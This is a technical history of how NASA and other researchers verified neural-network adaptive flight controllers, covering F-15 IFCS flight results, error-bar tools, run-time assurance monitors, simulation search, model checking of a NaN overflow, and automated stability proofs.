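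Part of the derivation is exact for the F-15's sigma-pi networks. Their output is a weighted sum of fixed products of the inputs, so it is linear in the weights, and S is quadratic in them. The approximations matter more for networks with a hidden layer, which the tool can also handle. Such networks may have several separate sets of weights that each fit the data fairly well. Jacklin and colleagues warn that the tool cannot distinguish a local solution from the best one, so it may put a narrow error bar around a poor answer.

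If the formula uses a fixed noise level and old data never lose their influence, A only grows and the error bar at a given input only shrinks, however badly the network starts to perform. A tool for damaged aircraft must therefore re-estimate the noise or let the uncertainty in the weights grow over time. Jacklin and colleagues mention two settings that engineers calculate from measurement noise and process noise. Allowing for process noise can make the weight uncertainty grow, because it treats the correct weights as slowly changing.

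### Simulated failures and what the error bar omits

In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* (2004), Gupta and Schumann reported three simulations of the F-15. In the first, the aircraft had no faults and the pilot gave a command at 1.5 seconds. The network produced a small correction for inaccuracies in the controller's model. Its 95 percent band widened while it adapted, then narrowed again.

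In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at 1.5 seconds, at a different angle in each. The network had to produce much larger corrections, and the band was much wider. One failure brought the aircraft very close to its stability limit. In that run the network's output oscillated widely, and the band was widest.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues then simulated a canard failure at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, with a series of quick stick movements in opposite directions. The band was narrow before the failure and widened sharply after it. During later stick movements the network was still adapting, but the band was much narrower, which they took as a sign that the network was learning to handle the failure.

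In all these runs, the width of the band changed as an engineer would hope, but neither paper reports how often the true value fell inside it. Checking this would have been natural, because a simulator can supply the true value, and a 95 percent band should contain it about 95 percent of the time. The simulations therefore show that the band is useful as a relative warning, but not that its percentage is correct.

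The percentage is doubtful because the formula assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. A jammed surface produces a steady error in one direction. Successive errors are also alike, and if ten are practically the same, the calculation counts one piece of evidence ten times. This can make the part of the band due to the weights about three times too narrow.

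Jacklin and colleagues suggest that the tool could, with modification, guarantee a maximum network error for certification. A 95 percent band falls far short of that guarantee. The F-15's networks updated 80 times a second, so even a perfectly calibrated band would miss the true value about four times a second on average. In the same paper, they more realistically propose using the band as a signal to stop or restart learning.

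The band also describes only the network, not the aircraft. In a separate analysis of pitch handling, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues approximated the aircraft's response with a simple model, first for the healthy aircraft and then for a damaged one whose network had finished learning. The damping ratio fell from 1.1 to 0.63, the natural frequency fell from 2.9 to 2.02 radians per second, and the effective delay rose from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds. Because the network had finished learning, its band could well be narrow, but the aircraft still responded differently from a healthy one. The simple model also matched the damaged aircraft less well, so the figures for that aircraft are less certain than those for the healthy one.

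A network's error bar may also be wide for a correction so small that it hardly affects the flight. A pilot or backup system therefore needs both the error bar and measurements of the aircraft's motion. When NASA flew the confidence tool on the F-15, engineers could compare its output with the controller's tracking errors.

Later designs build the stability proof and confidence estimates into the controller. Joshi and Chowdhary (2021) use a Lyapunov-based rule to adjust the last layer of a deep network in real time, while a slower process retrains the inner layers on collected data. This keeps the proof manageable because the output depends linearly on the last layer's weights, as it does in a sigma-pi network. The network is Bayesian, so it provides confidence intervals for its predictions, and its randomness adds some of the persistent excitation that learning needs. *Control-Theoretic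 Techniques for Online Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks in Dynamical Systems* (Elkins and Fahimi, 2024) also applies control theory to updating deep networks after deployment. The early IFCS networks were small enough to let every weight adapt, but in later designs the choice of which layers may change in flight has become part of the safety argument.

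## Flight tests and run-time safeguards, 2003 to 2015

In 2006 NASA flew a piloted F-15 whose online-learning networks could move the control surfaces, although nobody had proved the complete system stable. Burken and Larson (2009) report in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the project had tried to prove stability with Lyapunov's method, but the attempt was not conclusive. The team instead limited what the networks could command and kept a conventional controller ready to take over. Meanwhile, the US Air Force was looking for ways to prove that such arrangements were safe.

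### The 2006 flights

In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe how the team tested the second IFCS design against two simulated failures. The networks in this design correct the commanded accelerations directly.

In one simulated failure, the software locked the left stabilator, either at its position in steady flight (the trim position) or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. With one working stabilator, pulling the stick back produces half the usual pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that pulling back produced more roll than pitch.

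The other failure made the aircraft less stable. The canards normally move with the angle of attack, and the aircraft is unstable without this movement. Engineers multiplied the movement by a chosen number, the canard multiplier. At 1, the canards moved normally, at 0 they stayed still, and at negative values they moved in the opposite direction.

Two pilots rated the aircraft at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. In one task they flew in formation with an F-18, deliberately moved out of position and then returned. In the other they held a gunsight on an F-18 during a 3 g turn. They used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for loss of control. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as level 1, 4 to 6 as level 2, and 7 to 9 as level 3. They also rated the tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and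 keep it swinging. The project's target was to improve handling by one level after a simulated failure.

The table gives the ratings for precise formation flying with the stabilator locked. Lower numbers are better on both scales.

| Pilot | Locked position | Handling, networks off | Handling, networks on | Oscillation, networks off | Oscillation, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, falling to 3 |
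| A | 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Trim | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 4 | 2 in pitch, 4 in roll |
| B | 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 5 in roll |
| B | 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 2 in roll |

The networks brought no consistent improvement, and in two cases Pilot B's roll handling fell to level 3. Pilot A's two ratings for the trim position also show how easily such a test can mislead. Pilot A first rated the failure 5 with the networks off, but a fault in a control channel ended the flight before Pilot A could try it with them on. By the next attempt, Pilot A had got used to the failure and rated it 3 with the networks off. The networks met the project's target when compared with the first rating but made no difference when compared with the second.

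Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had adapted too, unconsciously moving the stick diagonally during formation flying, which cancelled much of the unwanted roll. Bomben and colleagues suggested bringing in guest pilots who would fly with only the largest failures, without first getting used to smaller ones.

Results with the gunsight were mixed as well. When the stabilator locked at trim, Pilot A's rating for bringing the sight onto the target improved from 5 to 3. But when it locked 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B's rating for fine tracking in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6.

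With the lock 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A said the aircraft felt less sluggish with the networks on. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes were able to measure some of the improvement. The frequency at which the pitch response peaked had risen from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, closer to the reference model's. Around that frequency, the networks also cut the roll caused by pitch commands by about 30 percent.

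### Why the roll response got worse

To find the cause of the roll oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the network weights recorded at the end of each formation task into a linear model of the aircraft. They then changed one weight at a time.

Most of the trouble came from a weight in the pitch network that multiplied the roll command, so that a sideways stick movement also changed the pitch command. In the worst case the weight was 0.33. Setting it to zero made the roll response normal again, but the aircraft then pitched more whenever the pilot rolled it, because the weight had been reducing that pitching.

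A second weight, in the roll network, could have removed the side effect. Its recorded value was −0.15, and moving it to −0.5, the most negative value the software allowed, restored the roll response with no apparent drawback. With the lock 4 degrees from trim, this weight did offset the problem, and Pilot B had no roll oscillation.

The network had failed to make this change because of its dead zones, thresholds below which the learning rule treats an error as zero. Engineers had recorded the errors during moderately aggressive simulated flying without a failure and set the thresholds 20 percent above those errors. Formation flying mostly involves pitch, and even during the roll oscillation the roll error stayed below its threshold, so the roll weights hardly changed.

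Dead zones help prevent parameter drift, and Bomben and colleagues report that real sensor noise did not disrupt the learning. But the dead zones also stopped the network from correcting an oscillation that the pilot could clearly feel. Smaller dead zones would have let the network respond, but it would also have reacted to more of the errors in ordinary flying.

### Stability margins with the networks on and off

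The canard failure gave clearer results. At a multiplier of −0.5, the failure had been milder than the simulator predicted, so the networks had little to correct. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth describes later flights with more negative multipliers. The pilot moved the stick back and forth at steadily increasing frequency, and Bosworth combined the measured response with a model of the controller to calculate the stability margins.

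An unstable aircraft needs feedback to hold it steady, so too little gain is dangerous. The table converts Bosworth's gain margins from decibels into the percentage by which the gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop could tolerate.

| Canard multiplier | Gain could fall by, networks off | Gain could fall by, networks on | Phase margin, networks off | Phase margin, networks on |
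|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

At −1.5 the networks therefore more than doubled the permissible loss of gain. The tolerance for delay improved less, from about 0.15 seconds (a phase margin of 17.4 degrees at 1.98 radians per second) to about 0.21 seconds (46.3 degrees at 3.91 radians per second). The loop had become faster, so each hundredth of a second of delay used up more of the phase margin.

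These margins apply to a controller with fixed weights, because Bosworth had to hold each weight at its average value over the manoeuvre. In flight, however, the weights kept changing. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.5 without resetting the networks, they raised the loop gain further and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft then followed its reference model more closely, but a resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that a continued rise in gain could eventually excite vibrations in the aircraft's structure.

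The learning rule could not prevent the stability margin from shrinking because it responded only to tracking error, and a shrinking margin produces no extra error until the aircraft starts to oscillate. Bosworth therefore recommended measuring the margin in flight and using it in the adaptation.

Bomben and colleagues had to tune the system extensively, often in piloted simulation, before it worked well across its flight envelope. They say this contradicts the promise of robustness to unforeseen failures, which was one of the main arguments for online learning.

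### The confidence tool in flight

NASA also ran the confidence tool on the F-15. The tool puts an error bar on a network's output. In a 2006 briefing, Jacklin showed the tool's output for the pitch network alongside the controller's tracking errors during a 2-degree stabilator failure. The tool indicated high confidence when the errors were small.

That agreement is encouraging, but it covers the easier part of the problem. A warning tool also has to respond when a network is doing badly, and Jacklin gave no rates for missed or false warnings. Pilot B's roll oscillation would have been a hard test because the roll errors were below the dead zone and the roll weights were nearly steady, so neither would have been an obvious sign that the pilot was struggling.

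### Simpler adaptation on an F/A-18

NASA's next series of adaptive flights used a modified F/A-18 and much simpler controllers. In 2011 Curtis Hanson and colleagues at NASA described tests of three designs. The simplest had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll, whereas the F-15's controller had 23 weights. Two pilots flew all three designs and a non-adaptive controller with simulated failures, so that the researchers could compare the benefit of each added complication with its effect on handling.

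A later experiment used an F/A-18 to test a controller for a launch vehicle. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes an algorithm from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that adjusts a single number, the total gain of the attitude controller. It can raise the gain to improve tracking or lower it when it detects an unwanted resonance. Like the F-15's learning rule, the algorithm cannot predict this kind of oscillation, and it can respond only after signs of the oscillation appear.

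Having only one adaptive gain also makes analysis easier. If the gain must stay within a fixed range, engineers can calculate conventional stability margins for values throughout that range. They still have to show that changing the gain in flight does not itself cause problems, but they no longer have to consider every combination of 23 weights. However, a single gain cannot cancel the roll produced by a jammed stabilator.

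### What made the F-15 flights acceptable

The F-15's learning software ran on a single research computer with no backup. The team assumed this computer could fail at any moment and send the most extreme command possible, known as a hardover. Four redundant flight computers, running software developed to the strictest level, checked each network command before using it.

The flight computers also enforced limits on the aircraft's state. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, gives the wider of two sets of limits: altitude from 15,000 to 35,000 feet, Mach number from 0.55 to 0.95, angle of attack from −4 to 12 degrees, and normal acceleration from −2 to 5 g. If any value went outside its range, control returned to the conventional system.

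These limits were not enough. In one simulation, the team inserted a pitch-up hardover. The system disengaged the network when the acceleration reached 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the lateral acceleration was unacceptable but never reached the limit, so the network stayed engaged.

The team therefore added a floating limiter, which kept a moving window around each network command. A command could change at any rate inside the window. The window followed the command slowly, which allowed the large but gradual corrections needed to retrim a damaged aircraft. When a command reached the edge, the limiter slowed it to the speed of the window and signalled the network to stop learning. If the command stayed at the edge too long, the flight computers disengaged the network.

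In the pitch settings that Larson and colleagues publish for a stabilator locked at trim, the window size is 52 degrees per second squared, the window can move by 90 degrees per second squared each second, and a command may stay at the edge for 0.1 seconds before the network disengages. If the research computer failed and suddenly commanded 250 degrees per second squared, the limiter would pass 52 at once and about 9 more over the next tenth of a second, assuming that 52 is the distance from the centre of the window to its edge. The controller would therefore receive about 61 degrees per second squared before the network disengaged. In the pitch-up simulation, the limiter reduced the peak from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g.

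After a disengagement, the system faded to conventional control over one second. The pilots required that this transition disturb the aircraft by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.

Structural loads needed a separate check, because a locked surface makes the others move in unusual combinations. With the stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim, for instance, the right stabilator moved another 3 degrees and each aileron more than 5 degrees just to keep the aircraft level. The team initially flew only manoeuvres whose predicted loads were no more than 70 percent of the design limit, though some aileron loads reached 84 percent. The cut-off for later software was 80 percent. Engineers tested it by inserting a hardover at every half-second of a simulated manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs.

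Burken and Larson list a loads monitor among the onboard safeguards. Bomben and colleagues, however, report that the monitor's model needed more memory than the flight processor had, so engineers used it before flights and in the control room instead. The engineers later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough to use on board anyway.

As a further safeguard, the team began with the mildest failures and cleared each one before trying the next. Engaging the networks and a failure could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room approved and checked each selection. The pilot also had three ways to disengage.

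The floating limiter disengaged the networks 14 times. Bomben and colleagues say that it caused no nuisance disengagements in normal flying, although aggressive flying triggered it a few times. In simulation it was sometimes too strict and disengaged the network almost immediately after the largest failures, when a damaged aircraft would most need help.

Disengaging the system was also safer in these flights than it would be in an emergency, because the left stabilator worked and the software was only holding it still. The pilot got an undamaged aircraft back. After real damage, the conventional controller would have to fly the same damaged aircraft that the network had trouble controlling.

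### From limits to run-time assurance

Jacklin argued in 2008 that if engineers cannot show that an adaptive controller is reliable in every condition, they can either give it a narrower task or fly it with tools that continuously monitor it. The Air Force Research Laboratory had been working on the wider problem since 2003, in a programme called Validation and Verification of Intelligent and Adaptive Control Systems (VVIACS). Lockheed Martin and its partners examined the control methods that future unmanned aircraft were likely to need and asked which ones existing checks could not cover at an acceptable cost. A successor programme, Certification Techniques for Advanced Flight Critical Systems, tried out new methods on flight software.

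In 2015, John Schierman and colleagues at Barron Associates, which had worked on the fuel-gauging network, set out a run-time assurance framework for the Air Force. An unverified controller flies the aircraft while a verified monitor checks the aircraft's state. The monitor hands control to a verified backup controller before the aircraft reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software while a system was running. If the new software malfunctioned, a simpler, well-understood controller took over. Engineers using Simplex derive the switching point from what the backup controller can do, whereas NASA tuned the limits for the F-15's safeguards in a simulator.

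Suppose the motion of an unstable plant follows:

x′ = x + u, with u between −1 and 1

When x is positive, the strongest correction is u = −1, which gives x′ = x − 1. This is negative only if x is below 1. The same reasoning applies when x is negative, so the backup can recover only if x lies between −1 and 1.

Switching at 1 would be too late if the monitor acts only every 0.1 seconds, because the network could be pushing the wrong way in the meantime. In the worst case it holds u at 1, and starting from x₀ the plant reaches:

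x(t) = (x₀ + 1)eᵗ − 1

For x(0.1) to stay below 1, x₀ must be below 2e^(−0.1) − 1, or about 0.81. The monitor must therefore switch by the time x reaches about 0.81 in either direction. If it acted 80 times a second, like the F-15's safety monitors, the threshold would be about 0.975. The simulated F-15 disengaged at 6 g but still reached 10.5 g because its limit left no such allowance.

This argument holds whatever command between −1 and 1 the network outputs, even if its weights drift or its training fails. Engineers instead have to prove that the monitor measures x correctly and on time, that the switch works, and that the backup recovers from every state inside the boundary. All three components can be ordinary, fixed software, which existing methods are much better at checking.

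### What remains hard

Even a guaranteed recovery can be slow. If x is 0.80 at one check, the network can push it to 0.989 by the next. The backup then needs 3.8 seconds to bring x down to 0.5, because its strongest correction barely exceeds the plant's own drift toward the boundary. A steady disturbance of 0.02 in the direction of that drift would make recovery impossible. Sensor errors also lower the threshold. If the measurement of x can be wrong by 0.05, the monitor has to switch at 0.76.

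Damage is a more serious problem because it can make the monitor's switching threshold unsafe. Suppose it makes the plant 20 percent more unstable, so that x′ = 1.2x + u. The backup can now recover only if x is within about 0.83 of zero, and the monitor should switch by 0.64. A monitor still using the old threshold of 0.81 could switch too late for any allowed command to bring the plant back. Setting the right threshold requires an accurate model of the plant, which engineers lack after unexpected damage. Run-time assurance is therefore better suited to an unproven controller on a healthy aircraft than to the emergencies for which NASA wanted online learning.

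The boundary is also much harder to calculate for a real aircraft, which has many interacting states instead of one. Engineers often find a Lyapunov function for the backup controller and use a region in which the function stays below a chosen value. The aircraft cannot leave that region while the backup is flying it, but the region may be much smaller than the true safe region, so the monitor will sometimes take control when there is no danger. The F-15's overly strict limiter had a similar effect.

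Schierman and colleagues also considered aircraft with several functions, such as flight control, guidance and mission planning, each with its own monitor and backup. The combinations need checking too, because a backup guidance system might request a turn too tight for the backup flight controller. Engineers therefore have to state what each function guarantees and what it assumes about the others.

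More recent work does part of the proof while the system runs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, start with a neural controller and a barrier function, which is intended to prove that the system stays safe. The barrier function must be negative in every unsafe state, and the system's motion must never take it from positive to negative. This function is often another trained neural network, so it can be wrong, and checking it everywhere becomes impractical as the number of states grows, as it did with Zakrzewski's grids.

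One run-time monitor checks only the states the system could reach soon. If it observes the system every ε seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds to act, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε. The 2ε allows one ε for the calculation and one for the wait until the next result. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation.

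Looking further ahead makes the monitor more cautious. In the earlier example plant, with ε and h both equal to 0.1 seconds, if the monitor's only information about u is that it lies between −1 and 1, it has to look 0.3 seconds ahead and must give a warning once x passes 0.48, compared with 0.81 before. Predicting the controller's behaviour more precisely would reduce needless warnings. Henzinger and colleagues also assume that the predicted region always contains the system's real path. Like the fixed boundary, this assumption can fail after damage because the prediction still describes the undamaged plant.

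## Searching simulations for failures and model-checking the code, 2005 to 2012

Run-time monitors limit the harm from faults engineers have missed. Between 2005 and 2012, researchers at NASA and elsewhere also looked for better ways to find those faults on the ground. Some steered simulations towards failures. Others tried model checking, which explores the states a program can reach and reports any that break a stated rule. Others had a computer search for a stability proof.

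### Why Monte Carlo simulation was too sparse

Engineers depended on simulation because simpler analysis left out too much. Jacklin and colleagues give the example of a stuck rudder, which a linear model cannot represent because the rudder pushes the aircraft steadily to one side. Engineers usually used Monte Carlo simulation, running the simulator many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

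Jacklin describes a version in which engineers pick a few values for each uncertain quantity and simulate every combination. The number of runs grows as quickly as Zakrzewski's grids did. With five values each, three quantities need 125 runs and eleven quantities need 48.8 million. If each run simulates 10 seconds of operation in real time, the larger set takes more than 15 years.

Every flight controller has to cope with a range of speeds, altitudes and aircraft weights. Tests of an adaptive controller must also cover different learning gains, initial network weights and types of damage it may have to handle. Jacklin concluded that engineers could test only a very sparse set of values, which would leave large regions untested and would not be acceptable for certification.

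Drawing the values at random avoids the grid but finds rare failures slowly. If a failure occurs only when four quantities each fall within a particular twentieth of their range, one random run in 160,000 will trigger it on average.

### Following the fall in stability

One remedy Jacklin describes is RASCLE (Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation), a tool from NASA's Langley Research Center that searches for instability in as few runs as possible. It connects to an existing nonlinear simulation, finds which change in the uncertain quantities reduces stability fastest, and continues the search in that direction.

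For example, suppose two uncertain quantities, p and q, are both zero at their expected values, and the stability margin is:

m = 1 − 0.3p − 0.4q

Three runs are enough to estimate the slopes: one at the expected values, one with p slightly larger and one with q slightly larger. The margin falls fastest when p and q grow in the ratio 3 to 4, and it reaches zero at p = 1.2 and q = 1.6, the nearest unstable point. A real margin does not fall in a straight line, so the program must re-estimate the slopes after each step. With eleven quantities, each estimate takes 12 runs, so a search of 20 steps takes about 240 runs instead of 48.8 million.

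Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite (2005) used global optimisation to find the most dangerous commands a pilot could give to a high-performance aircraft. This method tries distant points as well as nearby ones, so it is less likely than a local search to settle on a bad case and miss a worse one. They searched for the worst pilot inputs and the worst errors in the aircraft model at the same time, and found that leaving out the model errors could be misleading. Jacklin and colleagues describe another NASA tool, the Automated Neural Flight Controller Test, which scores each run by how badly it breaks the engineer's criteria. It can then use a genetic algorithm, which mixes and alters the inputs of earlier runs to produce new ones.

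RASCLE also needs a measure of stability that falls gradually before a failure, but a programming error can turn a normal output into a meaningless one in a single step.

### Covering every combination of three

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used a method that does not need a slope. They assumed that most failures depend on only a few inputs at once, so they divided each input's range into bins and chose a set of runs in which every combination of bins for any three inputs appears at least once. The program picked a random value within each bin.

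This takes few runs because each run tests many combinations at once. With eleven inputs there are 165 ways to choose three, so one run covers 165 combinations. With five bins per input there are 20,625 combinations in all, and the Ames method covered them in 487 runs. The same number of purely random runs would miss about 410 combinations on average.

The guarantee covers combinations of at most three inputs. Any four inputs have 625 combinations of bins, so 487 runs must miss at least 22 percent of them. The runs can also miss a failure region much narrower than a bin, even if it depends on only one input.

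After the runs, the researchers analysed the results with two kinds of machine learning. AutoBayes grouped runs that behaved alike, which helps when nobody has labelled them as good or bad. TAR3, a treatment learner, then looked for the input ranges that most increased the proportion of failures. For example, suppose 10 of 100 runs fail, and 8 of those failures are among the 20 runs in which one gain was above 0.5. Choosing that range raises the failure rate from 10 to 40 percent, so TAR3 would report it. Engineers have to set a minimum number of runs for each range, because a range containing only three runs can easily have a 100 percent failure rate by chance.

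### A fault in the IFCS model

In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) applied these methods to a model of the IFCS design in which networks correct the commands directly. The model was written in Simulink, a program for building controllers as block diagrams. Researchers had used it in 2001 to study neural networks, and nobody had planted errors in it for the test.

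They varied eight gains of the conventional controller and three learning gains of the networks, which gave the eleven inputs and 487 runs. Each run simulated 10 seconds of flight in 0.005-second steps, while the pilot made one set of quick back-and-forth movements in pitch, roll and yaw together.

Thompson and colleagues did not have the model's requirements, so they chose their own signs of failure. The table lists the limits they set, with the changes per step converted into rates.

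| Quantity | Limit | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sideslip angle | Change of 5 degrees in one step | 1,000 degrees per second |
| Angle of attack | Change of 30 degrees in one step | 6,000 degrees per second |
| Altitude | Change of 1,000 feet in one step | 200,000 feet per second |
| Roll rate | 200 degrees per second | The same |
| Pitch rate | 110 degrees per second | The same |
| Yaw rate | 30 degrees per second | The same |

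They also counted any run in which an output became infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for undefined arithmetic such as infinity divided by infinity. The limits on altitude and the two angles would catch simulations that had broken down numerically but very little bad flying. An aircraft would have to climb at about 60 kilometres per second to exceed the altitude limit, for example.

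Slightly over half of the runs failed, producing NaNs. The fault was therefore easy to trigger, but the controller would not necessarily fail on half its flights, because its designers would normally fix all eleven gains before use.

The treatment learner found only one input that was significant by itself, a gain in the conventional roll controller. Its normal value was 0.5, and the runs varied it from 0.1 to 0.6. Fewer than 10 percent of runs succeeded when the gain was between 0.54 and 0.60. Below 0.54, failures were still almost as common as successes, and no part of the full range was safe. If the runs were spread evenly, about 58 had a gain of 0.54 or more, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the failures. Treating the high gain as the cause and keeping it below 0.54 would therefore have left most of the failures in place.

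Thompson and colleagues then repeated the same 487 runs without the networks and got no NaNs. Together with the learner's result, this suggested that the NaNs came from the network that corrects the roll command.

### Model checking the network's code

Model checking works best on software whose variables take only a few values. Jacklin and colleagues report that the avionics company Rockwell Collins used it on the mode logic of a flight guidance system for business and regional jets. Every variable was either true/false or limited to a list of named values, and the check took less than an hour.

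A flight controller's variables are continuous, so the controller has an enormous number of possible states. Even if engineers round three rotation rates and six network weights to 100 values each, there are 10¹⁸ states. Storing one byte for each would take a million terabytes.

Coarser rounding reduces the number of states, but Jacklin and colleagues warn that it can hide important ones. For example, a disturbance that starts at 10 and grows by 1 percent per time step should double in 70 steps. But if the model rounds to the nearest whole number, it turns 10.1 back into 10 every time, and the disturbance never grows.

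Thompson and colleagues avoided rounding by using MCP, a model checker that works directly on C and C++ code. They generated the code automatically from the Simulink model. MCP still had to hold every state in memory, and it ran out of memory on its first pass around the simulation loop, during the networks' learning calculations. With the networks removed, it completed several passes before running out, but a full 10-second run has 2,000 passes.

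The team therefore used the simulation to narrow the problem. They recorded everything that entered and left the roll network, and found a time step at which all the inputs were ordinary numbers but one output was NaN. They gave MCP those inputs and the code for the roll network alone, which was small enough to fit in memory. The researchers had modified MCP to detect NaNs, and it listed the variable values that led to the failure. Comments in the generated code identified the corresponding block in the diagram. The program was passing a value to an exponential function without checking its size. When the team limited the value, the NaNs disappeared.

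In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, eˣ becomes too large to represent once x exceeds about 709, so the computer returns infinity. Later arithmetic can turn the infinity into a NaN ("not a number"), and any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad value can spread around the control loop. A limiter that reduces a command only if it is greater than the limit will let a NaN through, because that comparison is always false for a NaN. Thompson and colleagues warned that such a result could have been fatal on an aircraft.

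An ordinary debugger that stopped at the first NaN would probably have found the same line as the model checker, because the code follows a single path when given a single set of inputs. Exhaustive checking has an advantage when the inputs can vary, but here the simulation had already supplied the failing case. Schumann had recommended in 2002 that engineers test functions such as the exponential over their whole input range. Such a test would have revealed the overflow, but not that the network could produce an input large enough to cause it.

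Thompson and colleagues also suggested abstract interpretation, which tracks ranges of values through a program instead of individual values. If the analysis can show only that a variable lies between −1,000 and 1,000, it will warn that the exponential may overflow. The warning may be false, because the variable may never exceed 5 in practice, but a correct analysis never misses a real overflow. For this kind of fault, abstract interpretation could have been more direct than running hundreds of simulations.

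Without requirements, Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether the mistake was in the controller's design or in its translation into a program. Their repair, limiting the value, prevents the NaN but does not explain why the value became so large or show that the aircraft then flies well. The code was a research tool rather than flight software, so its failure rate cannot be used to estimate that of the software that flew on the F-15.

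### A learning network as a set of automata

In 2005 researchers at the University of Kent tried to model-check the learning process itself. Their network had two input neurons, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Its task was to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers described each neuron as an automaton, a machine that moves between a few named conditions. A neuron waits for its inputs, calculates for 5 units of time, then sends its output to the next layer and adjusts its weights. The neurons run in parallel and exchange values through channels. The researchers set a deadline of 5,000 time units and added a test automaton that would enter a "fail" condition if the network, still training, gave a wrong answer after the deadline.

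The model checker Uppaal showed that the test automaton could never reach "fail" and that the neurons could never get stuck waiting for one another. The network therefore always learned the task in time and did not later unlearn it. Engineers lacked this kind of guarantee for adaptive flight control, where a controller may have only a few seconds to learn.

XOR has only four possible inputs, however, and the network trained on the same four throughout. A flight controller keeps receiving new inputs, and its outputs affect which ones come next. The proof also covers only the starting weights and learning rate in the model. The Kent group regarded it as a preliminary test before trying realistic controllers, and the memory problems at Ames suggest how difficult that step would have been.

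### Searching for a proof

A stability proof can cover infinitely many states without listing them. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari (2010) used a computer to find such a proof for a neural adaptive controller of the kind NASA flew on the F-15. The engineer supplies a template, which is a formula with some of its numbers left blank, and the computer looks for numbers that complete the proof. Tiwari called the method bounded verification because it searches only for proofs that match the template.

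One of Tiwari's rules proves that a system will always return to a desired region, provided that some assumption holds. It requires a function V and a positive number ε such that, whenever the system is outside the region:

- V is positive.
- V falls at a rate greater than ε.

V cannot keep falling at that rate and stay positive, so the system must return to the region before V reaches zero.

For a simple example, let x be an unwanted motion and d the part of the damage that the network has failed to cancel:

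x′ = −2x + d

The assumption is that d is never larger than D, and the desired region is where x is no larger than r. Neither D nor r has a value yet. With V = x², the rate of change of V is −4x² + 2xd. The computer must therefore decide whether this statement is true:

there is an ε > 0 such that, for every x and d with |x| > r and |d| ≤ D, −4x² + 2xd < −ε

Tiwari used QEPCAD, a program that simplifies such statements about real numbers by eliminating the variables that follow "there is" and "for every". The statement reduces to D < 2r. From this, the engineer can work out how much error the network may leave if x is to return to a given region. For example, if D is 0.1, x will always return to within 0.1 of zero.

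The rule also gives a time limit, which partly answers Jacklin's complaint that stability proofs do not show how long learning takes. With D and r both equal to 0.1, ε can be 0.02. If x starts at 0.5, V has to fall from 0.25 to 0.01, which takes at most 12 seconds. The limit is safe but loose, since the equation shows that the motion takes no more than 1.1 seconds.

Tiwari applied this approach to a model with three rotation rates, a reference model, a conventional controller, an inversion and a network whose weights change continuously. The damage could vary in any way the assumptions allowed, and the analysis did not specify which functions of the aircraft's motion the network uses. The study verified this controller and analysed the learning procedure in two other kinds of adaptive controller.

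The completed function V is a certificate that another program can check without repeating the search. It can also serve as a run-time monitor that raises an alarm if V stops falling as the proof requires. Engineers can rerun the search after changing the design, an advantage Tiwari also mentions in *Symbolic Verification of Adaptive Systems*. If the search fails, the controller may still be stable, because a proof may exist that does not fit the template.

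Size is the main obstacle. Tiwari acknowledged that automated tools could verify only small designs and that even five variables were sometimes too many. In the worst case, the running time of QEPCAD's method grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. By comparison, a detailed NASA simulation of a scaled-down transport aircraft had 278 state variables without a controller. Tiwari's model held the angle of attack, sideslip angle and throttle fixed, and omitted sensor noise, delay and limits on the control surfaces.

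Tiwari and Thompson's team both presented their work at the same aerospace conference in April 2010, and their methods could easily have given opposite results for the same controller. Tiwari's equations use real numbers, which never overflow, so a proof about them could be correct while the program still produced NaNs. The simulations found the overflow because they ran the controller as a computer program. But Jacklin stresses that testing cannot prove the absence of errors and depends on engineers to think of the right scenarios. Another 487 clean runs after the repair would not have shown that the controller was stable. An engineer relying on either result would need the other as well, plus evidence that the equations and the program describe the same controller.

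### Directed testing in 2025 and 2026

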